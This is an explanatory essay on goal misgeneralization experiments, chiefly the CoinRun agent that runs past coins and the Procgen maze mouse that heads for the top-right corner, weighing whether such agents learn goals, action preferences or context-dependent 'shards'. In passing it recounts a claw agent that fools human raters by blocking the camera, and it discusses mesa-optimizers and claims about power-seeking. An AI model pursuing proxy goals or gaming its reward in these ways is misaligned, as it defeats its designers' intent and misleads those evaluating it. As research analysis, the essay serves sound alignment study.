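# What goal misgeneralization experiments reveal about the form of learned goals

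## What were these experiments, and what forms can a learned goal take?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system, outside the conditions of its training, keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what training rewarded. Researchers produced the first clear examples in 2021 with small neural networks that play video games. In the best-known example, a network that had learned to reach a coin ran past it to the end of the level. Later writers have used these experiments as evidence about what AI systems in general come to pursue. The strength of that evidence depends on what the networks had learned, which may have been a goal in the ordinary sense of the word or something else.

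### Reinforcement learning in one small game

The networks learned by reinforcement learning. An agent, here a computer program, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make behaviour that earned reward more likely. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) uses a simple game that shows all these parts. The agent is a grey circle in an eight-by-eight maze that also contains an object, such as a red cross. On each turn the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall does nothing. Reaching the object earns a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other move earns −0.1, so wandering lowers the total reward. The episode also ends after 200 moves if the agent has not reached the object. Each episode takes place in a new maze, so the agent cannot simply memorise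 a route.

The agent receives the maze as an image of 128 by 128 pixels. Its policy, the function that takes in the image and outputs the next move, is a neural network whose moves are close to random before training. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), belongs to a family that trains two parts together. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current position. PPO makes the actor more likely to repeat a move in similar positions if it turned out better than the critic estimated, and less likely if it turned out worse.

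The agent's only input in this game is pixels. The reward goes to the training algorithm, so once training stops, someone could delete the reward from the game's code and the agent would behave exactly as before. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that after training, a system's output no longer depends on the objective its designers trained it on. Whatever steers the agent after training is in the network itself.

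The training distribution consists of the mazes the agent trained in, each of which contained a red cross. A maze with a red ring and a blue cross is outside that distribution, or "out of distribution". The reward never distinguished reaching something red from reaching a cross, because one object was always both. We therefore can't predict where the agent will go in the new maze from how well it did in training.

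### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a definition that Brown and Young still follow in substance. They write the training reward as a function R, which assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent in changed conditions still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, R′ ≠ R, and so earns low reward. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective, which an observer infers from what the agent does. A formal version compares how well the agent's path fits a goal-directed agent with how well it fits a mere device. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues do not formally define what counts as low reward.

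Goal misgeneralization requires two conditions. First, training must be varied enough to produce robust skills, since an agent in a monotonous environment tends to memorise a sequence of moves. Second, there must be a proxy, something that is correlated with reward in training but may not be later. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real task requires varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. Whether the agent then follows the proxy depends mostly on the built-in biases of the network and the training algorithm.

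Plain incompetence does not count as goal misgeneralization. In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues illustrate a loss of capability with a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by changing the contrast. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, flipped another agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the top of the map. Their definition also requires that the agent be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would be enough to make it do so. This matters in borderline cases, such as a network that cannot recognise a coin away from the end wall. It might be unskilled at finding coins, and it would be odd to say that it had the skill but used it for something else.

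*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks whether its trained agents are competent by running them on levels where the intended objective and the proxy coincide. On levels where the two differ, it scores the agents by both the true reward and a proxy reward that was not used in training. Agents that do badly by the true reward but well by the proxy reward have kept their competence.

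Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give a reason for distinguishing the two failures. An agent might plan using a learned model of how the world responds to its actions and a separate learned model of reward. Improving the world model would probably make the agent more competent, but if the reward model is wrong, the same improvement makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong thing.

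Goal misgeneralization also differs from the problem of a badly specified reward. Ngo and colleagues describe an agent whose designers wanted it to grab a ball with a claw and rewarded it based on human judgements of what a camera showed. The agent learned to hold the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping. It scored well because the reward failed to capture what the designers wanted. In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores badly on a reward function that can be correct.

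In all of these experiments, two features coincide or nearly coincide in training, and the experimenter separates them in testing. The pairs are the coin and the right-hand end of the level, the cheese and the top-right corner of a maze, the colour and shape of a target, and collecting keys and opening chests. Where the agent goes in testing shows which feature its behaviour follows. Hubinger and colleagues had sketched this design in 2019 with an imaginary maze in which every door is red during training, while the test has blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

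### Four things the agent may have learned

Suppose a designer alters Brown and Young's maze so that the cross always lies against the right-hand outer wall, and trains an agent until it reaches the cross every time. At least four things could now be steering the agent, and they could all produce the same path on the training mazes. They produce different behavior when the agent's usual means stop working or its usual cue moves. Psychologists have long tested animals this way. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that has learned where to find water in a maze. The experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops running to the old place after minimal training, psychologists take that as evidence of a goal, because a rat acting from mere habit would keep going there.

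The agent may have a goal over world states, meaning a preference about how things end up, whichever actions bring it about. Ngo and colleagues describe a policy with such a goal as one that selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. If the favoured outcome is being next to the outer wall, an agent whose usual corridor is blocked will take another route, even one that begins with a long stretch to the left. It will still go to the wall if the cross is moved to the middle of the maze, whereas an agent that had learned to favour contact with the cross would go to the middle. Hubinger and colleagues describe a more demanding version, in which the network searches internally through possible plans and picks those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call such a learned system a mesa-optimizer.

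An action preference is simpler. The agent favours moving right, wherever that leads, and the preference doesn't involve the wall or the cross. If someone opens a gap in the outer wall and adds more maze beyond it, the agent continues through the gap, whereas an agent with the goal of being next to the wall would stop there. Every step of a detour to the left goes against the preference, so the agent should tend to stall at a blocked corridor unless some other learned skill takes it round.

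The agent may also follow rules triggered by observations, often called heuristics. Such a rule links a feature of the picture to a move, without representing or comparing outcomes. For example, the agent might step towards the pale strip that marks the outer wall. It would then also head for a similar strip painted elsewhere, and would lose that piece of behaviour if the strip were erased. The rule keeps producing the same move even when that move no longer has its usual effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a thermostat. If someone alters the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat does not adapt. Moving the cue is not enough to show that the agent is following a rule, however, because an agent with the goal of being next to a pale strip would also walk to the painted one. Nor does one successful detour prove that the agent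 has a goal, since a network can hold many rules, including some for the detours it met in training.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They add that a trained policy generally fails this test because nothing updates it after training, while the training process passes because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. Applied strictly, this definition would rule out goals in most of the agents in these experiments before anyone tested them. It seems fairer to change something that the agent can see. An agent that receives one picture at a time and has no memory cannot discover that someone has swapped its left and right controls, whatever it has learned, but it can see a wall across its path.

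The last candidate is a set of context-dependent goals, several learned tendencies whose influence on behaviour varies with the situation. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues proposed this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) for one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which goes to the cheese in some mazes and towards the top-right corner in others. Some sources call such tendencies "shards", a word from Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's theory of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises the theory as saying that values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by past reinforcement. LessWrong's entry on *shard theory* extends the term to computations in artificial networks. In the altered maze, an agent of this kind might go to a displaced cross when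 it starts nearby and to the outer wall when it starts far off. If its usual route fails, it may find another, or a different tendency may take over. Almost any single result fits this hypothesis, so it is harder to refute than its rivals. It is useful only if features of the situation predict which tendency will guide behaviour. It also leaves open whether each tendency is a preference about outcomes, a bundle of rules or something else.

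### What the experimenters meant by "goal"

The definition of goal misgeneralization allows any of these forms. R can depend on actions as well as states, so a reward for moving right, regardless of what follows, can serve as R′. A network full of rules can also fit the definition, as long as its behaviour looks like optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that having a behavioural objective may mean very little, since even a bottle cap arguably has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

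Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "goal" to mean goal-directed or optimising behaviour, and they allow that other objectives might explain what their agents did. They also write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization", and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Similarly, Shah and colleagues say that their definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor a "desire" to pursue it.

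Some later readers have drawn stronger conclusions from these results. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, call the studies "the most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence". They cite them to support the thesis that capable models can acquire "internal goal structures" at odds with their developers' aims, and they go on to discuss self-preservation and power-seeking. Yet in the same paragraph they say that the CoinRun agents learned "directional preferences", which may be no more than a tendency to press one button. Such a preference can be a goal in the behavioural sense that Langosco and colleagues intended, but showing that an agent has an internal goal structure requires further evidence.

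Researchers can get such evidence. Ngo and colleagues called it an important open question how far networks of this sort plan towards goals without a built-in planner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) have since shown that reinforcement learning can produce such planning. They found plans in the internal activations of an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and changed its behaviour by intervening on those plans. But the Sokoban agent is a different network, trained on a puzzle that researchers commonly use to study planning, so the result can't be assumed to carry over to an agent that runs to the end of a level.

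## Did the CoinRun agent aim for the end of the level, or only run right?

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a single coin at the far right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well trained agents cope with levels they have never seen. Chasms, saws and pacing enemies along the way can kill the character. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

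Langosco and colleagues used the version of CoinRun in Procgen, OpenAI's suite of sixteen games with randomly generated levels. They trained an agent with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The coin gave a reward of 10 and always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The network was feedforward, so it chose each move from the current picture alone and kept no memory of earlier ones. The original game painted the character's velocity onto every picture, but according to *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the Procgen version does not. The agent therefore could not directly read which way it was moving or remember a coin that had left the screen.

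In the test, the experimenters put the coin at a random place that the character could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped chasms, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level. It did this consistently across training runs with different random seeds. In training, every successful level had ended at the coin beside the end wall, so reaching the wall with no coin there was a new situation, and the agent had not been taught what to do next. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained their own agent on the same number of levels and steps. In one of their examples, it jumps up and down against the end wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

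Shah and colleagues replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory, and averaged their results over ten training runs. Their agent also ran to the end. In the randomly selected recordings in *coinrun videos*, a web page on the replication, it dodges monsters on the way and then stays there until time runs out, with no reward. So the lack of memory can't be the whole explanation.

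### How much of the coin-taking is accidental?

An agent that only runs right will hit many coins by accident, so the number it collects means little without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin and reach the end of the level if it couldn't see the coin. Their trained agent did this less often, even when every coin in training had been at the end of the level, so seeing the coin apparently has some influence on its behavior.

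The coin may influence the agent without attracting it. The measure counts episodes in which the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. A coin in an unfamiliar place could lower that count by drawing the agent in, or by disrupting its movements so that the character dies or gets stuck more often. Langosco and colleagues measured deaths and stalls on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end, so their figures don't show which of these happened.

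Shah and colleagues compared average reward over 1,000 episodes, which depends only on coins taken. Their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, and they concluded that it took coins only when it happened to run into them. Neither this agent nor the earlier one reliably went for the coin, but the two results are in some tension. Both could be correct, because the agents differed in training algorithm and memory, and the two groups measured different things.

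Armstrong and colleagues used a cruder baseline, a blind policy that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It took the coin in 55.50% of levels, while their trained agent took it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. With that many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent comes across more coins because it survives longer, avoiding monsters and lava and getting stuck less. Their comparison can't test this, since the two policies differ in skill as well as in how they respond to coins. Testing the trained agent with the coin made invisible would have kept skill the same. Their scores are also quite different from those of Langosco and colleagues, and a member of that group confirmed to them that the two groups had used different baselines.

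The 55.50% figure shows that a policy that only goes right earns the full reward in more than half of the levels. Placing the coin at random is therefore an imprecise test of what an agent is aiming for, and most of the evidence comes from levels where the coin lies off the main route.

Armstrong and colleagues mainly wanted to correct the behaviour. Their ACE agent (for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") used unrewarded pictures from 50 test levels to form two candidate rewards, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could pick the correct reward by comparing two pictures. After further training on the coin reward, ACE took 71.70% of the coins, while a version that pursued the average of the two rewards took 65.42%.

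### The critic and the permeable wall

To find out what the agent had learned to do instead of seeking the coin, Langosco and colleagues examined its critic and actor separately.

The critic estimated future reward for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This was true even at the end of the level, where the coin always was in training, which is evidence against the explanation that the critic values the coin but fails to recognise it in unfamiliar places. The critic probably didn't need the coin, because the end wall was just as reliable a sign in training that reward was near, and it covers many more pixels.

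After training, the critic doesn't affect the agent's moves, so Langosco and colleagues tested the actor separately. They changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. If the actor were heading for the place that the critic rates highest, it should stop at the wall or turn back after overshooting. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked at around time step 35, when the character was just to the left of the wall. Langosco and colleagues call what the actor learned a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

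The way PPO trains the actor and critic helps explain this. The agent usually saw the end wall shortly before getting the reward, so the critic learned to value that view highly. Moving right worked well for the actor nearly everywhere, and it never lost reward by going too far because the coin always ended the level first.

In the wall test, the agent's failure to come back after its character passes through the wall is evidence that it was not aiming for the wall. Passing through is not enough to show this, because an agent that wanted to be at the wall might press against it and go through before anything in the picture showed that the wall would give way. By the time the character is through, though, the wall is on its left, and the agent had only ever approached it from the other side, so the agent might be aiming for the wall but unable to recognise it from behind. But a goal that depends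 so heavily on a familiar view is hardly a preference about where the character ends up, and I see no reason to prefer this explanation to the simpler one that the agent was never aiming for the wall.

Shah and colleagues describe the CoinRun agent's goal as reaching the end of the level, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still gives the learned goal as "go to the end of the level". In the wall test, however, the actor left the place where the last wall stands whenever it could, so if that place is the end of the level, the actor did not have this goal. Langosco and colleagues first list "navigating to the right-hand end of the level" as their hypothesis, but after the wall test they favour "move right".

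In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would act differently once something else guaranteed that outcome. A person who waters plants to make them grow would stop if the plants were certain to grow anyway. With the coin directly in front of it, the CoinRun agent still carried on to the end of the level, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. They do not test the end of the level in the same way, although they too describe it as the goal that the agent learned. The permeable wall provides something close to that test. The agent keeps moving right after the character has reached the wall at the end of the level, so by this criterion it did not intend to reach the wall either. The criterion works best for systems that adapt optimally to any change in their surroundings, and Ward and colleagues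 acknowledge that the CoinRun agent may not be one.

### What the network responds to

Another kind of evidence comes from attribution methods, which trace a network's output back to the parts of the image, or the internal features, that contributed to it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton et al. (2020) applied one to a CoinRun agent they had trained for about two billion time steps. In a middle layer, they found features that respond to coins, saws and enemies. The coin feature tended to raise the critic's estimate of the chance of success. At one moment the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall as a coin.

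Hilton and colleagues' positive attribution for the coin seems to contradict Langosco and colleagues' finding that the coin adds nothing. But Hilton and colleagues trained a different network for ten times as long, on the original game with the painted velocity, and studied it on ordinary levels, where the coin and a long wall always appear together. As they point out, if the critic's estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end of the level comes into view, the network could add one point each for the coin and the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. The total is the same on ordinary levels, so training doesn't favor either division. A positive attribution for the coin on these levels is therefore poor evidence about what the critic would do if the coin and the wall were apart.

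Hilton and colleagues suspect that correlations like this one also explain why some attributions have the wrong sign, so that a saw occasionally counts in the agent's favour. Their coin feature also responded strongly to the patch of the picture that showed the character moving right at full speed.

The attribution method adds another ambiguity. In its simplest form, it multiplies how active a feature is by how strongly the output depends on that feature. If a displaced coin received little attribution, the network might have failed to detect the coin, or it might have detected the coin and given it no weight. Editing the network directly is more informative. When Hilton and colleagues removed the saw feature from their network, deaths by saw rose from 0.37% to 12.76% of levels. When they made the saws invisible instead, the unedited network died by saw in 32.20% of levels, so it evidently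 had other ways of detecting saws. They made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

In Langosco and colleagues' attribution maps of their own critic, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They warn that the sign of an attribution is often hard to interpret and that the coin might still matter somewhat. Like most of the attribution evidence, these maps cover only the critic. The actor shares the critic's image-processing layers, but the permeable wall shows that the actor can use them very differently.

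*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence about the agent's policy. The researchers trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun, then let an expert agent take over some of its moves on levels with displaced coins. As a theoretical upper limit, they trained two controllers on those levels to decide when the expert should step in. The first controller received the raw picture. It called on the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the activity in the next-to-last layer of the original agent's policy. It called on the expert 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to do so near ledges, whether or not a coin was there.

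Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin, but their evidence supports this only for the late layers. Earlier layers could still represent the coin, and later ones could discard that information because no move depended on it. In another version of the experiment, the expert took over whenever the agent's move probabilities were unusually spread out. This happened most often at the far right wall and rarely beside a displaced coin, so the coin rarely made the agent less certain about its next move.

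### Which readings survive

The table lists what each account of the actor predicts. Its last column covers a level where the actor must first go a long way left to get any further right.

| What steers the actor | Coin in a random place | Permeable end wall | Long detour to the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of reaching the coin | Goes to the coin | Goes through only if the coin is beyond | Takes it only if the coin is that way |
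| Goal of reaching the wall | Runs past the coin | Stops or comes back | Takes it if it leads to the wall |
| Goal of being as far right as possible | Runs past the coin | Goes through | Takes it |
| Preference for the action "right" | Runs past the coin | Goes through | Stalls at the dead end |
| Failure to recognise a displaced coin | Runs past the coin | No prediction by itself | No prediction by itself |
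| Observed | Usually runs past the coin | Went through 114 times out of 114 | No known test |

Langosco and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent trained on a fixed coin "might not recognize the coin" elsewhere. The results of Trinh and colleagues fit this well. So does a detail in Hilton and colleagues' study. The character is always at the centre of the picture, so in ordinary levels a coin never appears in the left half, which is where a coin the agent has just jumped over would be. The agent's failure to turn back is therefore weak evidence that it would not pursue a coin it could recognise. Networks of this kind do learn to find displaced coins when a few of the training levels contain them. But a recognition failure explains only why the agent passes the coin, not why it then walks through a wall, so it has to be combined with one of the other accounts.

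That leaves two possibilities. The agent may have a goal of being as far right as possible, or it may prefer the action "right". Its behavior at the permeable wall doesn't distinguish them, because every step through the wall satisfies both. Its other behavior doesn't help much either. In one of Armstrong and colleagues' levels, it stays to the left of some monsters and never goes on, which rules out an unconditional urge to press "right". However, an agent could combine a preference for moving right with a learned rule for avoiding monsters, and an agent with the goal of being far right might also refuse a risky passage. The endless jumping at the end wall could be an attempt to get over it or a learned rule for clearing crates that the sight of any obstacle triggers. Langosco and colleagues ran their agent-versus-device calculation on a separate gridworld, not on CoinRun.

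A detour level could test whether the agent aims for the end of the level or only runs right. The character would start near a dead end on its right, below a ledge that continues further right. The only steps up to the ledge would be some distance to the left. The level should contain no coin. The whole route should fit in one image because the agent has no memory.

If the agent stayed at the dead end, the result would still be hard to interpret. Ordinary CoinRun levels run from left to right, so the agent may never have learned to follow a route that starts by going left. It might also take one step left, receive an image with open ground on the right, and step back. The experimenters could vary the length of the detour, starting with a step or two, to find out whether the agent can turn back at all. They could also train a new agent on levels with detours and a coin at the far right, then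 test it on detours of unfamiliar shapes. That would establish whether the new agent can follow detours, but the result would be about a different agent from the original.

No one appears to have published such a test of the standard agent, but two variants of the game come close. In CoinRun-Platforms, coins are scattered across platforms and the agent occasionally has to retrace its steps. This variant is described in OpenAI's web article *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, which has the same title as the original paper. *A Brief Look at Generalization in Visual Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced a version with the coin at either the far left or the far right. In both cases the researchers trained agents on the modified levels, so going left was part of what earned reward. The missing test would present the detour to an agent that has only ever earned reward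 by going right.

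## Does one utility function explain which way the maze agent goes?

The CoinRun agent usually runs past a displaced coin, so it offers little evidence about how an agent weighs one goal against another. The maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained offers more, because it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. A utility function assigns a value to each outcome, and an agent that has one chooses the option with the highest expected value. If the same utility function predicted which way the agent goes in every maze, there would be little reason to think the agent has several goals that take over from one another.

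Maze, like CoinRun, is a game from the Procgen suite. The agent controls a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of 10 when it reaches the cheese, which ends the episode. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. They have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. The agent receives a picture of the whole maze at every step and has no memory.

In the first version of the experiment, the cheese was always in the top-right corner during training. When the experimenters then put it in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of networks with the cheese placed randomly within a square region in that corner, with sides ranging from 1 to 16 squares. The larger the region, the more often the mouse found cheese placed anywhere in the maze, but it kept using location as a proxy until the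 region was quite large. Mini and colleagues, who examined the networks for sizes 1 to 15, report that the networks for sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five squares. A region of size 15 covers many mazes entirely. Even so, Alex Turner, who supervised their study, found a few recordings in which the size-15 mouse did not go to the cheese, which he mentions in the discussion under Peli Grietzer and Turner's *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent* (2023).

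Most of the later work concerns the size-5 network. It reached the cheese in nearly every training episode, so its wandering in the test mazes does not indicate that training stopped too early.

### Why the 5 × 5 version matters

When the cheese is always in the corner, "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" both earn full reward. A simple account is that training eliminates every goal that earns less than full reward, and the built-in biases of the network and the algorithm then determine which remaining goal the agent learns.

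Turner disputed this view in a comment on Mini and colleagues' first write-up of the maze project. In the 5 × 5 version, going to the corner does not earn full reward, because a mouse there may still have to find the cheese. If reward came first and biases only broke ties, training would have eliminated the corner as a goal, and the agent would go to the cheese in every maze, which it does not. Turner concluded that the network had learned several context-dependent goals rather than a goal "compatible with training". Some of these goals would not earn full reward if the agent pursued them alone.

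A reader replied by asking whether anyone believed that reward takes absolute priority and biases only break ties. A network that had memorised the training levels would also earn full reward. The reader argued that if reward took absolute priority, training would nearly always produce memorisation, which hardly anyone predicts, so biases must do more than break ties.

Before publishing any results, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, asked people what they expected in a questionnaire in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. One respondent gave a 0.5% probability that the network had a single objective that it planned over, and another wrote that a single objective would be surprising. These answers are weak evidence about the field as a whole, because the respondents were volunteers on a forum where shard theory was a familiar topic, and the second had already talked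 to the team about its findings.

Some formal work did use this view. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" and uses it to study what trained agents will do. But the paper presents its result as holding under simplifying assumptions, which is a weaker claim than saying that real networks acquire their goals this way.

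Turner's argument also has a gap, because it rules out the corner as a goal but not other goals that would earn full reward on the 5 × 5 training mazes and still send the mouse away from the cheese in testing. One example is "take the cheese if it is near the top right, and otherwise go to the corner". The "otherwise" case never arose in training, so reward could not have counted against it. A defender of the simple picture can therefore always find a compatible goal that fits the agent's behaviour, but the set of compatible goals becomes so large that it predicts almost nothing about new mazes. Predictions must then come from the biases, which Langosco and colleagues mostly relied on anyway.

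The useful question is how complicated a goal has to be before it fits what the mouse does.

### What a discounting agent would do

A natural first candidate is a utility function that gives one fixed value to reaching the cheese and another to reaching the corner, and counts each for less the later it is reached. Reinforcement learning usually does this discounting by multiplying each reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. Langosco and colleagues trained with γ = 0.999.

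The choice arises at the decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner part. Call the value of the cheese c and the value of the corner k, and suppose that the cheese is s steps away and the corner t steps. The agent should choose the cheese when

γ^s · c > γ^t · k.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

s − t < ln(c/k) / ln(1/γ).

The right-hand side is the same in every maze, so the layout matters only through how many more steps away the cheese is than the corner. How close the two look on the screen should make no difference.

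In two example mazes, the corner is six squares to the right of the decision square and eight above it, and the direct route there takes 14 steps. In maze A, a straight corridor runs ten squares left to the cheese. In maze B, the corridor to the cheese goes four squares down, two right and four up, so it also takes ten steps but ends only two squares from the decision square. In both mazes, γ is 0.9, c is 10 and k is 12.

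| | Maze A | Maze B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from decision square to cheese | 10 | 10 |
| Steps from decision square to corner | 14 | 14 |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | 10 | 2 |
| Straight line from cheese to corner | 17.9 | 8.9 |
| Discounted value of cheese | 0.9^10 × 10 = 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Discounted value of corner | 0.9^14 × 12 = 2.75 | 2.75 |

The agent goes to the cheese in both mazes. If the corner is worth 16 instead of 12, its discounted value rises to 3.66 and the agent goes to the corner in both. No choice of c, k and γ sends it to the cheese in one maze and the corner in the other. The real agent samples its moves at random, but if the probabilities follow the discounted values, they should be the same at both decision squares. If the agent turns towards the cheese more often in maze B, this kind of utility function is wrong.

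The discount factor used in training, γ = 0.999 per step, makes the fixed-value account slightly less plausible. A hundred extra steps reduce a reward by less than a tenth, so an agent with that discount would go the same way in nearly every maze unless it valued the cheese and the corner almost equally. To explain why the mouse sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, the account needs either nearly equal values or a much steeper discount than the one used in training. Both are possible, since a network need not adopt the discount of its training algorithm.

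### What 10,000 runs showed

Grietzer and Turner ran the size-5 agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square. In the others, the mouse had no choice to make, for instance because the cheese lay on the way to the corner. Mini and colleagues add that they also left out mazes with the cheese in its old 5 × 5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

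To improve on that guess, they used logistic regression, which gives each measured feature a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. They fitted the weights on 80% of the mazes and tested them on the rest. Of eleven features that they tried, three were useful alone and also kept the same sign in combination with others:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
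- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

All three distances had negative weights, so the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese as any of them grew. Together they predicted the outcome in 82.4% of mazes, which cuts the error rate from 28.6% to 17.6%. The probability of reaching the cheese changed fairly smoothly with distance. Both questionnaire respondents had expected something closer to a cut-off, with the mouse going to cheese inside a certain radius and ignoring it outside.

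This accuracy alone can't show that the agent pursues context-dependent goals, though Mini and colleagues count it as evidence that it does. An agent with fixed values for cheese and corner would also go to different places in different mazes, and someone who measured the paths could predict where. The fact that straight-line distances help the prediction does count against fixed values.

The distance from the cheese to the corner helps most in predicting which way the agent goes. Removing it lowers accuracy from 82.4% to 75.9%. Removing the number of steps to the cheese instead lowers accuracy only to 81.9%, and removing the straight-line distance to the cheese lowers it only to 81.7%.

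These three features are not quite the right ones for testing the discounting rule, however, because they leave out t, the number of steps from the decision square to the corner. Another of Grietzer and Turner's regressions adds the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square. In a maze without loops, the route from the cheese to the corner has to pass through the decision square, so this number is s + t. Since s is already in the regression, the new feature adds the information about t.

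The feature's weight was positive, and accuracy rose to 84.1%. For a given walk to the cheese, a longer walk to the corner made the mouse more likely to get the cheese, as discounting predicts. Grietzer and Turner set the feature aside, partly because its sign was negative when used alone and partly because they saw no intuitive mechanism behind it. The change of sign makes sense because the feature, used alone, mixes the walk to the cheese, which should discourage the mouse, with the walk to the corner, which should encourage it. A reader of the first write-up had made a similar point about another feature that puzzled the team, the decision square's own distance from the corner.

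The agent may be more sensitive to path lengths, in the way a discounting agent would be, than its investigators acknowledged. But the fixed-value account still fails in this regression. Even with both path lengths included, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner keeps a large negative weight, and under that account it should have no effect.

Two mazes in the first write-up show the effect. In one, the mouse detours four squares to get cheese on its way to the top right. In the other, the cheese is only two squares off the route but further from the corner, and the mouse skips it. If the walk to the corner was also longer in the second maze, as it probably was, discounting predicts the opposite behavior.

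### How far to trust the statistics

The walking distance and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese usually increase together, with a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. The variance inflation factor, which measures how much this overlap increases the uncertainty of each weight, is about 4.65 for both, and values above 4 are a warning sign. It is 1.05 for the distance from the cheese to the corner, which hardly overlaps with the other two.

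Grietzer and Turner call their procedure non-rigorous. A statistician told them that no rigorous method would be easy to apply, so they settled for checking which features kept their sign across many regressions. They also edited mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the mouse reliably became less likely to step towards the cheese. Edits that changed the cheese's distance from the corner also had the expected effect. These edits are better evidence than the regressions because each one changes one thing and leaves most of the maze alone. The edits also help with a problem that the eleven features don't address. Cheese can be far from the corner only in a large maze, so that distance partly stands in for maze size.

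Edits to the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese were harder to make, and their results were mixed. The effect of this feature also failed to repeat in a second batch of 10,000 runs, where leaving it out did not reduce accuracy. Mini and colleagues later fitted the same three features to 13 of the networks, sizes 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The weight on straight-line distance was zero for three networks and positive for one, while the weights on the other two features were negative for all 13.

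That is a problem for shard theory, because Turner had singled out this effect. Before the project began, he proposed one behavioural experiment, to check whether straight-line distance to the cheese mattered after controlling for path length. He reasoned that nearby cheese should trigger cheese-seeking more strongly, because reward in training had always followed moves towards cheese that was close. Mini and colleagues still conclude in their paper that visual closeness to the cheese activates the goal of getting it, which looks too confident given the second batch.

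Even if the effect were well established, it would be poor evidence against a utility function. The discounting rule assumes that the agent knows how long each path is. An agent with fixed values might estimate path lengths partly from straight-line distance, and would then underestimate the walk to cheese just behind a wall. Straight-line distance would affect its choices because of this navigation error, even though its values stayed the same from maze to maze.

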